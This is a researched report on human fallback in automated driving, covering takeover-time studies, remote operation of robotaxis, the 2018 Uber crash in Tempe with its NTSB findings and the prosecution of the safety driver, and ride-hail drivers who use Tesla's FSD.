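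### A slow takeover at motorway speed

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. They had 26 people use an automated driving feature in a simulator, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, until it asked them to take over. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so at a simulated 70 mph. Those who were reading were slower, and their times varied more.

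A car at 70 mph covers 31.3 metres every second.

| Takeover | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 1.9 seconds | 59 metres |
| Average in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis | 2.72 seconds | 85 metres |
| Time budget that many experiments use | 7 seconds | 219 metres |
| Slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 25.7 seconds | 804 metres |

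The slowest participant travelled half a mile before taking over. Nobody had told participants to hurry, and the delay would be harmless on an empty road with the software still driving properly, but it was more than three times as long as a 7-second time budget.

The driver also needs part of the 7-second budget to stop the car. Britain's Highway Code gives a braking distance of 75 metres from 70 mph. If a car travelling at that speed is 219 metres from an obstacle when it alerts the driver, the driver must start braking within the first 144 metres, which the car covers in 4.6 seconds. A driver who responds in 2.72 seconds has nearly two seconds to spare, but one who takes six seconds, though still within the budget, would hit the obstacle at more than 50 mph unless they steered round it or the car had slowed itself.

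Averages hide these slow responses. Suppose that 95 of 100 drivers take over in 2 seconds and the other five take 16 seconds. The mean is 2.7 seconds, close to the meta-analysis figure, yet five drivers would miss a 7-second budget. Real distributions also have many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread rise together (correlation 0.82), so conditions that slow the typical driver tend to lengthen the tail as well. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that individuals could have taken much longer than the group averages they had pooled, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

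This affects blame as well as engineering. A driver among the slow five may have been careless, or may have needed more time to understand a complicated scene. If the designer chose the time budget knowing some people would miss it, the failures are a predictable result of that choice, even though each looks like an individual's mistake.

### What happens after the driver acts

Takeover time ends with the driver's first action, when the danger may still be growing. Wang and Zhou (2026) measured this on real roads in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They assembled 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from Level 2 assistance, recorded by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the assistance switched off.

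The main measure was time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With a 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second, a collision is three seconds away. Of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when assistance ended, 78.5 per cent reached a lower time to collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five. In takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after assistance ended.

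The reason is partly mechanical. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, time to collision starts to rise only when the driver is slowing, relative to the car ahead, at more than *c*²/*s*. In the 30-metre example this is 100 divided by 30, or 3.3 metres per second squared, about half the braking in the Highway Code's stop from 70 mph. Gentler braking still helps, but time to collision keeps falling.

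Wang and Zhou estimated that about three-quarters of these conflicts resolved within five seconds, with a median of 2.1 seconds. Their recordings came from cars fitted with software based on openpilot, an open-source driving system, and people who install such software may pay more attention to it than the average owner does. Still, the results come from thousands of ordinary takeovers, which simulators cannot provide, and are evidence that it is too early to call the car safe when the driver first touches the brake.

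### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 people drive real cars on a test track with highly reliable driving assistance that they were supposed to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

The researchers, all from Volvo Cars, had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it, so a lapse in vigilance cannot explain these crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act. They recommended that carmakers either design automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the system only helps.

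In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) found that drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no sooner than drivers who did not have to. Everyone who crashed reported high trust that the automation would avoid the object. This is strong evidence for overtrust, though drivers who report high trust after a crash may partly be explaining why they crashed.

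A staged surprise on a closed track differs from a normal drive, and some people may have thought a garbage bag was safe to run over. But *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study published in 2026, found a similar lag with other hazards. Most drivers acted early when driving manually. With hands-off assistance, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later than in manual driving and came closer to a collision.

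In about two-thirds of the takeovers in Wang and Zhou's recordings that involved braking or steering, the driver acted while the assistance was still on. This looks more encouraging, but every clip contains a takeover, so a driver who stared at an obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it would not appear. Victor's test-track study is a better guide to that failure.

### Watching the road from an operations centre

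Remote workers face most of the same difficulties, with less information. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of the research, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption in some proposals that remote workers can easily replace a safety driver in the vehicle. They argue that remote operation is a fundamentally different task, in which workers have divided attention and a delayed view of the road, and that some of the proposed roles should not exist.

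A remote worker relies on cameras and screens, while a person in the car can also hear the traffic, feel the brakes and change their view by moving their head. Schrank (2026) points out that operations centres often imitate the driver's view, which can hide relevant objects and distort distances and angles. His experiment compared three camera perspectives, with 37 people giving remote assistance at a busy city junction. In a doctoral thesis, Mutzenich (2022) assumed that remote operators know less about a scene than someone in the vehicle and studied how long they need to catch up, which matters a great deal in a shared pool like Waymo's.

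Not feeling the vehicle move may affect remote drivers too. The German aerospace centre DLR (2025) used a real vehicle to study whether recreating its movements helps the remote operator. It concluded that designers need more research before a remote workplace can match driving from inside the car.

Delay has clearer effects. In a 2019 simulator experiment with 28 people, a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to worsen remote driving. A car moves 4 metres in that time at 30 mph, but 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so a low speed limit removes much of the danger. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) points to a similar threshold for people steering a small mobile robot. Their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. But the published statistics imply only ten participants, and a laboratory robot provides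 weak evidence of how people would drive a taxi remotely through a junction. Some of the delays that robotaxi companies reported in 2026 are in this range, but mostly for remote assistance, not remote driving.

Researchers disagree about how much variable delay impairs remote driving. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 review, describes long and variable delay as an unsolved problem that makes effective operation nearly impossible. But variable delay did not consistently worsen driving in the 2019 experiment. In another simulator study, *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), people who noticed an unannounced change in delay seemed more frustrated, but participants still drove well enough. The review's claim may hold for a bad mobile connection but not for ordinary fluctuations in delay.

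### How many vehicles one person can handle

A remote worker can be overloaded by too many vehicles or underloaded by too few. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) tested both by having 24 people watch three to nine simulated vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry. Participants only had to spot vehicles that might need help and pass them to someone else. Their awareness was best with five vehicles, they monitored best with five to seven, and they could cope with nine for a while. With only three, they tended to micromanage by handing over vehicles that did not need help.

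These numbers aren't directly comparable with Waymo's ratio of cars to assistants, because the Coventry participants watched continuously, while Waymo's assistants only answer requests. Bogg and colleagues note that some companies propose one remote operator for more than 30 vehicles. The Coventry results suggest that this is far too many vehicles if the operator must notice trouble without an alert. If the software reliably alerts the operator when help is needed, the limit depends more on how often it does so and how long each request takes.

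Switching between vehicles adds to the operator's work, because they have to leave one street scene and make sense of another. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 people handled requests from up to four automated vehicles at road works, using different methods of remote control. Experiments like this can compare screens and controls, but they involve far fewer simultaneous requests than a citywide failure would.

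The opposite problem is a shift in which little happens. Bainbridge called monitoring one of the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible", and reported that operators at one plant switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The Coventry volunteers' needless handovers look like a mild version of the same behaviour. Long idle periods are harder to study, because volunteers know that something will probably happen before the experiment ends. Remote-driving research has also relied heavily on novices in simulators, which *How well do drivers adapt to remote operation?* cites as a reason for studying remote drivers with experience on real roads.

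### Remedies with evidence from real vehicles

Automatic emergency braking has the strongest real-road evidence of any form of shared control. In a 2017 study of police-reported crashes in the United States, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that collision warnings combined with automatic braking cut the rate of cars striking the vehicle in front by about half. In those cars the computer was the driver's backup, which is the reverse of human fallback. Wang and Zhou's results suggest that braking support could also help just after Level 2 assistance switches off, while the driver's braking is still building up.

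A simulator experiment with 91 people extended that arrangement. Some participants supervised the automation as usual, while others drove and the computer took control only when an eye-tracking camera indicated that they were distracted. Using the computer as a backup keeps drivers in practice and avoids long periods of watching. But it gives up much of the convenience that people buy driver assistance for, so carmakers may be reluctant to sell it even if it proves safer.

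Evidence from real cars suggests that driver monitoring is a reasonable defence against phone use and sleep, but a weak one against misplaced trust in the automation. In Victor's test-track experiment, reminders kept drivers looking ahead and holding the wheel, but more than a quarter of them still crashed. The reminders did not prevent these crashes because a camera can check where someone is looking but not whether they expect the car to brake.

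Vehicles that reach a safe stop without help avoid the takeover problem most completely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the cost. If engineers could not provide one, she thought they should not build the process if its failure would be unacceptable. Waymo's driverless cars operate daily on public roads without anyone ready to take the wheel. Stopping still causes disruption, though, unless the car is out of everyone's way.

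### Remedies that mostly come from simulators

One way to address slow takeovers is to warn drivers earlier. Liang and colleagues found suggested time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, and evidence that 7 seconds is often too short. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and then adding a buffer. In the studies they examined, the suggested buffer averaged 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, for a total of nearly 9 seconds. They also warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

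Warning time is also limited by how far ahead the car can detect a problem. At 70 mph, a 15-second warning requires detecting it 469 metres ahead. A car can do this for a motorway exit, because the exit is on its map, but not for a mattress that has just fallen off a van. Graded warnings also need advance notice, so they suit predictable events. *When there is no rush to take over* studied 32 people approaching motorway exits in a simulator and compared a single request with a sequence that first informed the driver, then warned, then gave a command.

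Some real cars give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports a 2025 series of tests on two vehicles. On average, one asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. No driver could realistically rely on such a late request, so anyone using these cars has to notice the drift themselves, and it would be unfair to count the alert as a real chance to intervene.

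Better displays may help remote workers, too. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell gave operators a timer for stationary vehicles and an alert after ten seconds, which reduced needless interventions. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), touch cues improved participants' awareness of hazards without adding to their workload, but participants rated their own awareness and may have missed hazards without knowing it. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* tests a display that estimates the vehicle's current position, so that the remote driver does not steer by a delayed image. Limits on vehicles per operator also rest on simulations, so the Coventry figure of five to seven should be tested in trials before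 it is put into law.

### Fatigue and pay by the task

Takeover research has paid little attention to tired workers. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness and the length of automated driving out of their analysis because the original studies often did not record them, although both probably affect takeover time. They did include a small group of experiments in which people had their eyes closed before the takeover. This added 1.19 seconds compared with staying alert and doing nothing else, but closing your eyes on instruction is very different from being tired in the tenth hour of a shift.

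Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can also come from long monitoring or mental effort. A fatigued driver may show no obvious signs of sleepiness. A camera system that detects drooping eyelids could therefore miss fatigue in a ride-hail driver who is awake but slow to make sense of a junction.

None of these takeover or remote-operation experiments compared people paid by the task with people paid by the hour. There is good reason to expect a difference, because a driver who earns nothing between trips has an incentive to keep working when tired and to look at the phone when the next offer arrives. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it would matter whether the driver was holding the phone, since a handheld device slowed people much more than a hands-free visual task did. But volunteers in a simulator don't depend on the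 next fare for income, so these experiments don't measure the effect of that financial pressure.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary trucking, where drivers were not supervising automation. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, found that higher pay rates and pay rises were associated with fewer crashes at a large American haulage firm. Better pay may have attracted or kept safer drivers as well as changing how people drove. A platform could learn more by randomly assigning some drivers a guaranteed hourly rate and comparing their hours, phone use and responses to the assistance system with those of drivers paid by the trip.

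## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe and the prosecution of the safety driver

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel but looking down when the car hit Herzberg.

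The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had the car's logs and video from a camera facing Vasquez. It described the software's intended level as Level 4 because Uber had designed it to do all the driving on routes mapped in advance. During testing, though, a human had to watch the road constantly, as at Level 2. A law-journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, classifies the car as Level 3. That would change the case considerably, because a Level 3 user may look away until the car signals them to take over, which Vasquez was never allowed to do.

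### The last six seconds

The car was travelling north at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a point with no crosswalk. The software detected her with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
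| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; classified as "other", not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
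| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; too late to steer round; braking suppressed for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control, at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's recent positions and on a goal typical of the object's class, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane. Each time Herzberg's classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving sideways. It also treated objects in the "other" class as stationary and did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

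Uber had programmed the one-second suppression because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The pause applied when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the car slowed gently and sounded an alert.

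The car also limited how fast its braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the pause, the brakes would not have reached that maximum before the car reached Herzberg. Uber later removed the pause and quadrupled the limit.

### How Uber organised the testing

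A standard Volvo XC90 of that year could brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber's system switched this feature off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car would avoid a dummy or slow down significantly before hitting it. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had solved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and setting priorities for the brakes.

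Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one operator, who sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more test vehicles on the road. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber denied that cost was a factor. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the same workforce can test twice as many cars with one operator in each.

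Uber had a camera facing each operator but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. A supervisor told Wired that managers did not want operators to feel spied on. That concern would be reasonable in most workplaces, but these cars relied mainly on the operator's attention for safety.

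The work was repetitive. Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the software driving. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half, but long shifts don't explain this crash. The NTSB ruled out fatigue because Vasquez had had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before and had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Boredom is more plausible, because people are bad at watching for rare events.

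Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn about staffing. According to Wired, he complained that some operators seemed poorly trained, and urged the company to put a second person back in each car and shrink the fleet. Uber had no safety division at the time, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety.

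### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB gave as the probable cause Vasquez's failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system". It attributed this to her being "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed three contributing failures at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that ran the tests:

- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
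- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

The NTSB attributed all these failings to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Automation complacency means watching a system less carefully because it usually works. The other contributing factors the NTSB cited were "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk" and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". "Impaired" refers to the methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood.

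The NTSB did not mention the software's misclassifications, the suppressed braking or the disabled Volvo system by name in its probable cause statement. It covered them in separate findings and concluded that disabling Volvo's system had removed a layer of protection. Anyone who reads only the probable cause will therefore learn that the driver was distracted and the company was badly run, but will have little idea that the car had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without braking.

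The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars its accident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It investigates to prevent future accidents, so it wrote at length about Uber's management even though it listed Vasquez's inattention first among the causes.

Arizona's testing rules show how a human fallback can reduce scrutiny of a machine. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition, but did not require this of companies that had a person in the car. Because Vasquez was in the car, Uber did not have to make the statement, which the state had no process for checking.

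### Who answered for the death

According to Wired, Uber's representatives told police and federal investigators three days after the crash that the company's software had recognised Herzberg but done nothing to avoid her, because that was Vasquez's job. Ten days after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for a sum the daughter put in the low millions of dollars. It later settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Fortune (2018) pointed out that by avoiding a lawsuit, Uber also avoided a court precedent on who is liable for a self-driving car.

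The criminal case moved more slowly. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, and the NTSB did not adopt its findings on Uber's safety culture until eight months later. Her decision removed Maricopa's conflict of interest, so she sent the case back for a decision on further charges.

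Polk also doubted the video of the collision, which the police had already released. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the road at night found it much better lit than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, although he knew that someone would be there. The police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg.

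Maricopa prosecutors took the case to a grand jury in August 2020 and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried four to eight years in prison. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. The conviction was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, due to end in July 2026.

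Because of the plea, no jury decided what Vasquez had been looking at before the crash. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that her personal phone was playing the talent show *The Voice* throughout the trip. The camera showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, but did not show what she was looking at. She first told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no activity from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. At her sentencing, her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Even on her lawyers' account, she was looking at a phone instead of the road, but it would matter a good deal to Uber's responsibility if the messages were about work.

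### Elish's moral crumple zone

Almost two years before the crash, Madeleine Elish posted *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016) online, describing how an operator with little control over a system can end up blamed for its failure. In the published version (Elish, 2019), she also applied the idea to the Tempe crash.

One of her two main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

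The other example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning then misled the crew. It went silent when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand, the problem Bainbridge had identified in 1983.

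Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots make this kind of blame almost automatic. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Uber's test car fits this argument well. Its software reported no faults during the trip, and it suppressed the braking as Uber had programmed it to.

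Elish writes about how the public and the press see blame, not about legal liability, and she does not think that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and the press reported on it only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects misplaced blame mainly after a sudden, highly publicised accident with a visible operator. In Tempe, the police chief told a newspaper within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but that she would not rule out charges against the driver. Gizmodo summed up the debate over who was to blame with "In this case, it's the human" after the driver pleaded guilty five years later.

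### Why Vasquez is a difficult example

The strict definition of a moral crumple zone requires limited control, and Vasquez had a lot of control because she could have taken over instantly by braking or steering. Faulty instruments misled the Three Mile Island operators, and the Air France pilots struggled with contradictory warnings. Vasquez wasn't misled about the road in a comparable way, because she wasn't looking at it. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", NHPR reported.

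Uber had also trained Vasquez to watch for jaywalkers. Her three weeks of training included practice with motorised dummies on a closed course, and she told investigators that she routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Uber's phone ban was also clear. Flavio Beltran, an operator Uber had dismissed for taking a photograph at work, told Wired that Vasquez's conduct was far worse than his own.

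Automation complacency does not fully excuse the driver, either. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the software's performance on that trip cannot have led her to start it. Complacency could still have built up over the previous 70 or so loops, and the NTSB called her distraction a "typical effect" of it. But starting a television programme before setting off is a different kind of failure from losing concentration after an hour of watching an empty road.

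Uber faced consequences outside the criminal courts, contrary to what Elish's theory suggests. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, and the company closed its Tempe operation. In 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). That was well below investors' 2019 valuation of $7.25 billion, though other things had changed in the meantime.

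### Both accounts can be true

Vasquez almost certainly met three of the five conditions for a working fallback. She was present, had the skill, and had the authority to overrule the software.

It is less clear whether the operator had enough time to respond. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. That would probably have been enough, with little to spare, since the average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis took 2.72 seconds. But more than a quarter of the drivers in Volvo's test-track experiment hit an obstacle while looking at it, so an operator watching the road might still have waited for the car to brake. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to serve as a takeover request.

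Awareness was the condition that plainly failed, and both Vasquez and Uber had power over it. She could have put the phone away. Uber could have kept a second person in the car, checked the recordings, or installed a camera that sounded an alarm when an operator looked away for several seconds. It adopted all of these measures after the crash. Uber had reason to expect distraction from some operator, if not from Vasquez in particular, because it had 254 operators in Tempe alone and had already caught 18 across the company using phones, even though it seldom checked. Brady was right, and so was defence lawyer Albert Jaynes Morrison when he said at the sentencing that with one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

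Elish's concept therefore explains why only Vasquez was prosecuted better than it explains her guilt. There were good grounds for holding her responsible, but the NTSB had traced the crash to managers' decisions as well. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, as one later did in a case against Tesla, but Uber paid to settle the claims over the death, so no court decided how much of it was the company's fault.

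### An employee with a salary and a lawyer

Vasquez was an Uber employee, not a gig worker. She began driving her own car for Uber and Lyft in 2015 and joined Uber's self-driving unit in 2017, where operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, according to Wired. She lost nothing by stopping for a break and did not need to check a phone for the next fare. Standing's account of workers who bear the cost of waiting therefore does little to explain her distraction.

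Uber's share of the responsibility is easier to see because it employed Vasquez. The same company owned the car, wrote the software, chose the route and the hours, trained her and filmed her at work. Prassl's search for the employer among several businesses would identify Uber immediately. Employment also made it simpler for victims to seek compensation. When Herzberg's daughter sued Arizona for negligence, the state argued that Uber was liable for Vasquez as her employer, although the case was dismissed.

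It brought Vasquez some help, though it did not protect her from prosecution. Uber agreed to pay for a criminal defence lawyer, who sat beside her during her three-hour interview with the NTSB. Uber's lawyer was also in the room, and by then the company had told investigators that avoiding Herzberg had been Vasquez's job.

Her job was less secure than the benefits suggest. In May 2018, Uber laid off its nearly 300 Tempe staff. They received two months' pay under state law and another two months' in a package that included a non-disclosure agreement. Most had done nothing wrong, and some had seen the risks of working alone more clearly than the managers who introduced the practice.

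## Ride-hail drivers who carry passengers with Tesla's driver assistance switched on

Some Uber and Lyft drivers do a version of Rafaela Vasquez's job, watching software drive and taking over when it makes a mistake. They use their own cars, carry passengers, and earn the same fare whether or not the software is driving. The software is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways. Despite the name, it is Level 2 driver assistance, so the person at the wheel is responsible for the car at all times. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) confirms that this was still the case in August.

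### Eleven drivers and a rough estimate

Reuters' *Uber and Lyft drivers use Teslas as makeshift robotaxis, raising safety concerns* (2024) is the fullest account of the practice. Reporters interviewed 11 ride-hail drivers who used Full Self-Driving (FSD), which then cost $99 a month. Many of the drivers said it reduced their stress, so they could work longer hours and earn more. A driver who clears $20 an hour after expenses would cover the subscription by working five extra hours a month.

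The drivers also complained that FSD sometimes accelerated or braked suddenly for no apparent reason, and some had stopped using it for airport pick-ups, in car parks and around construction zones. Kaz Barnes, who had made more than 2,000 passenger trips with it since 2022, hoped one day to send his car out to work without him. *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* (Dow, 2026) reports that owners of ordinary Teslas with FSD still could not do this in September 2026, although Tesla was looking for buyers for fleets of its driverless Cybercab.

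Sergio Avedian, a Los Angeles driver who contributes to a YouTube channel for ride-hail drivers, told Reuters that 30 to 40 per cent of American ride-hail drivers with Teslas used FSD regularly. He based this estimate on conversations with drivers on the channel, who are probably keener on new technology than most. The estimate covers only drivers with Teslas, though some later coverage applied it to all ride-hail drivers.

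Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has since confirmed in a podcast that many Teslas are on the platform and that some of their drivers use FSD, according to Longport's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Hopes To Incorporate Tesla Robotaxis On Its Platform*. He did not confirm how common the practice is. A headline in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* gave "tens of thousands" as the number of Teslas using FSD, but that was the number of Teslas on the platform. Even so, the practice could easily be larger than Tesla's own supervised ride service in California, which has about 300 cars, according to Sherwood News. If only 10,000 Teslas were working for Uber in the United States, and Avedian's estimate were three times too high, at least 1,000 drivers would still be using FSD regularly.

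### The Las Vegas crash

On 10 April 2024, Justin Yoon was driving an Uber passenger through suburban Las Vegas with FSD on and his hands off the wheel. He was an enthusiast who posted videos under the name Project Robotaxi. His Tesla approached a junction at 46 mph, about the speed limit. According to heise's *Uber drivers in the USA use Tesla's FSD for robotaxis*, a large SUV in the lane to his right blocked the view for both Yoon and the car's cameras. It also hid the Tesla from a woman in another SUV, who ignored a stop sign and drove out in front of him.

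At the last moment Yoon took the wheel and steered right, so the car struck the SUV at an angle. His video does not show the Tesla braking or swerving by itself. He and his passenger had minor injuries, the other driver went to hospital, and the crash wrecked the Tesla. In their report, the police blamed the other driver for failing to give way.

That finding does not settle whether the Tesla should have slowed down. Yoon said the software did not react even after the SUV came into view. A cautious driver might have slowed before passing a vehicle that hid a side road, but many human drivers wouldn't have, so one crash is poor evidence that FSD is worse than a human driver. It is better evidence of how little time a supervisor may have to react. At 46 mph, a driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would travel 56 metres first, and someone emerging from behind another vehicle rarely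 leaves that much room.

Yoon later argued that robotaxis need lidar and radar to remove blind spots. Lidar could not have detected anything through the SUV blocking his view, but it might have detected the other SUV sooner once it emerged.

### What the platforms and regulators have done since

Uber and Lyft both told Reuters that drivers were responsible for safety. Uber cited its rule that drivers must make riders feel safe, along with Tesla's instruction to keep hands on the wheel. Lyft said its drivers agree not to behave recklessly. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, said the companies would be smart to ban the practice. David Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety preferred non-binding federal guidelines.

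The Rideshare Guy reported in April 2026 that Uber now has a more specific rule, which requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel while any driver assistance is on. This is a sensible minimum, but in Volvo's test-track experiments, holding the wheel did not make drivers respond any sooner. The rule is also easy to miss, because Uber's Community Guidelines for the United States and Canada cover seat belts, firearms and slamming doors but do not mention driver assistance.

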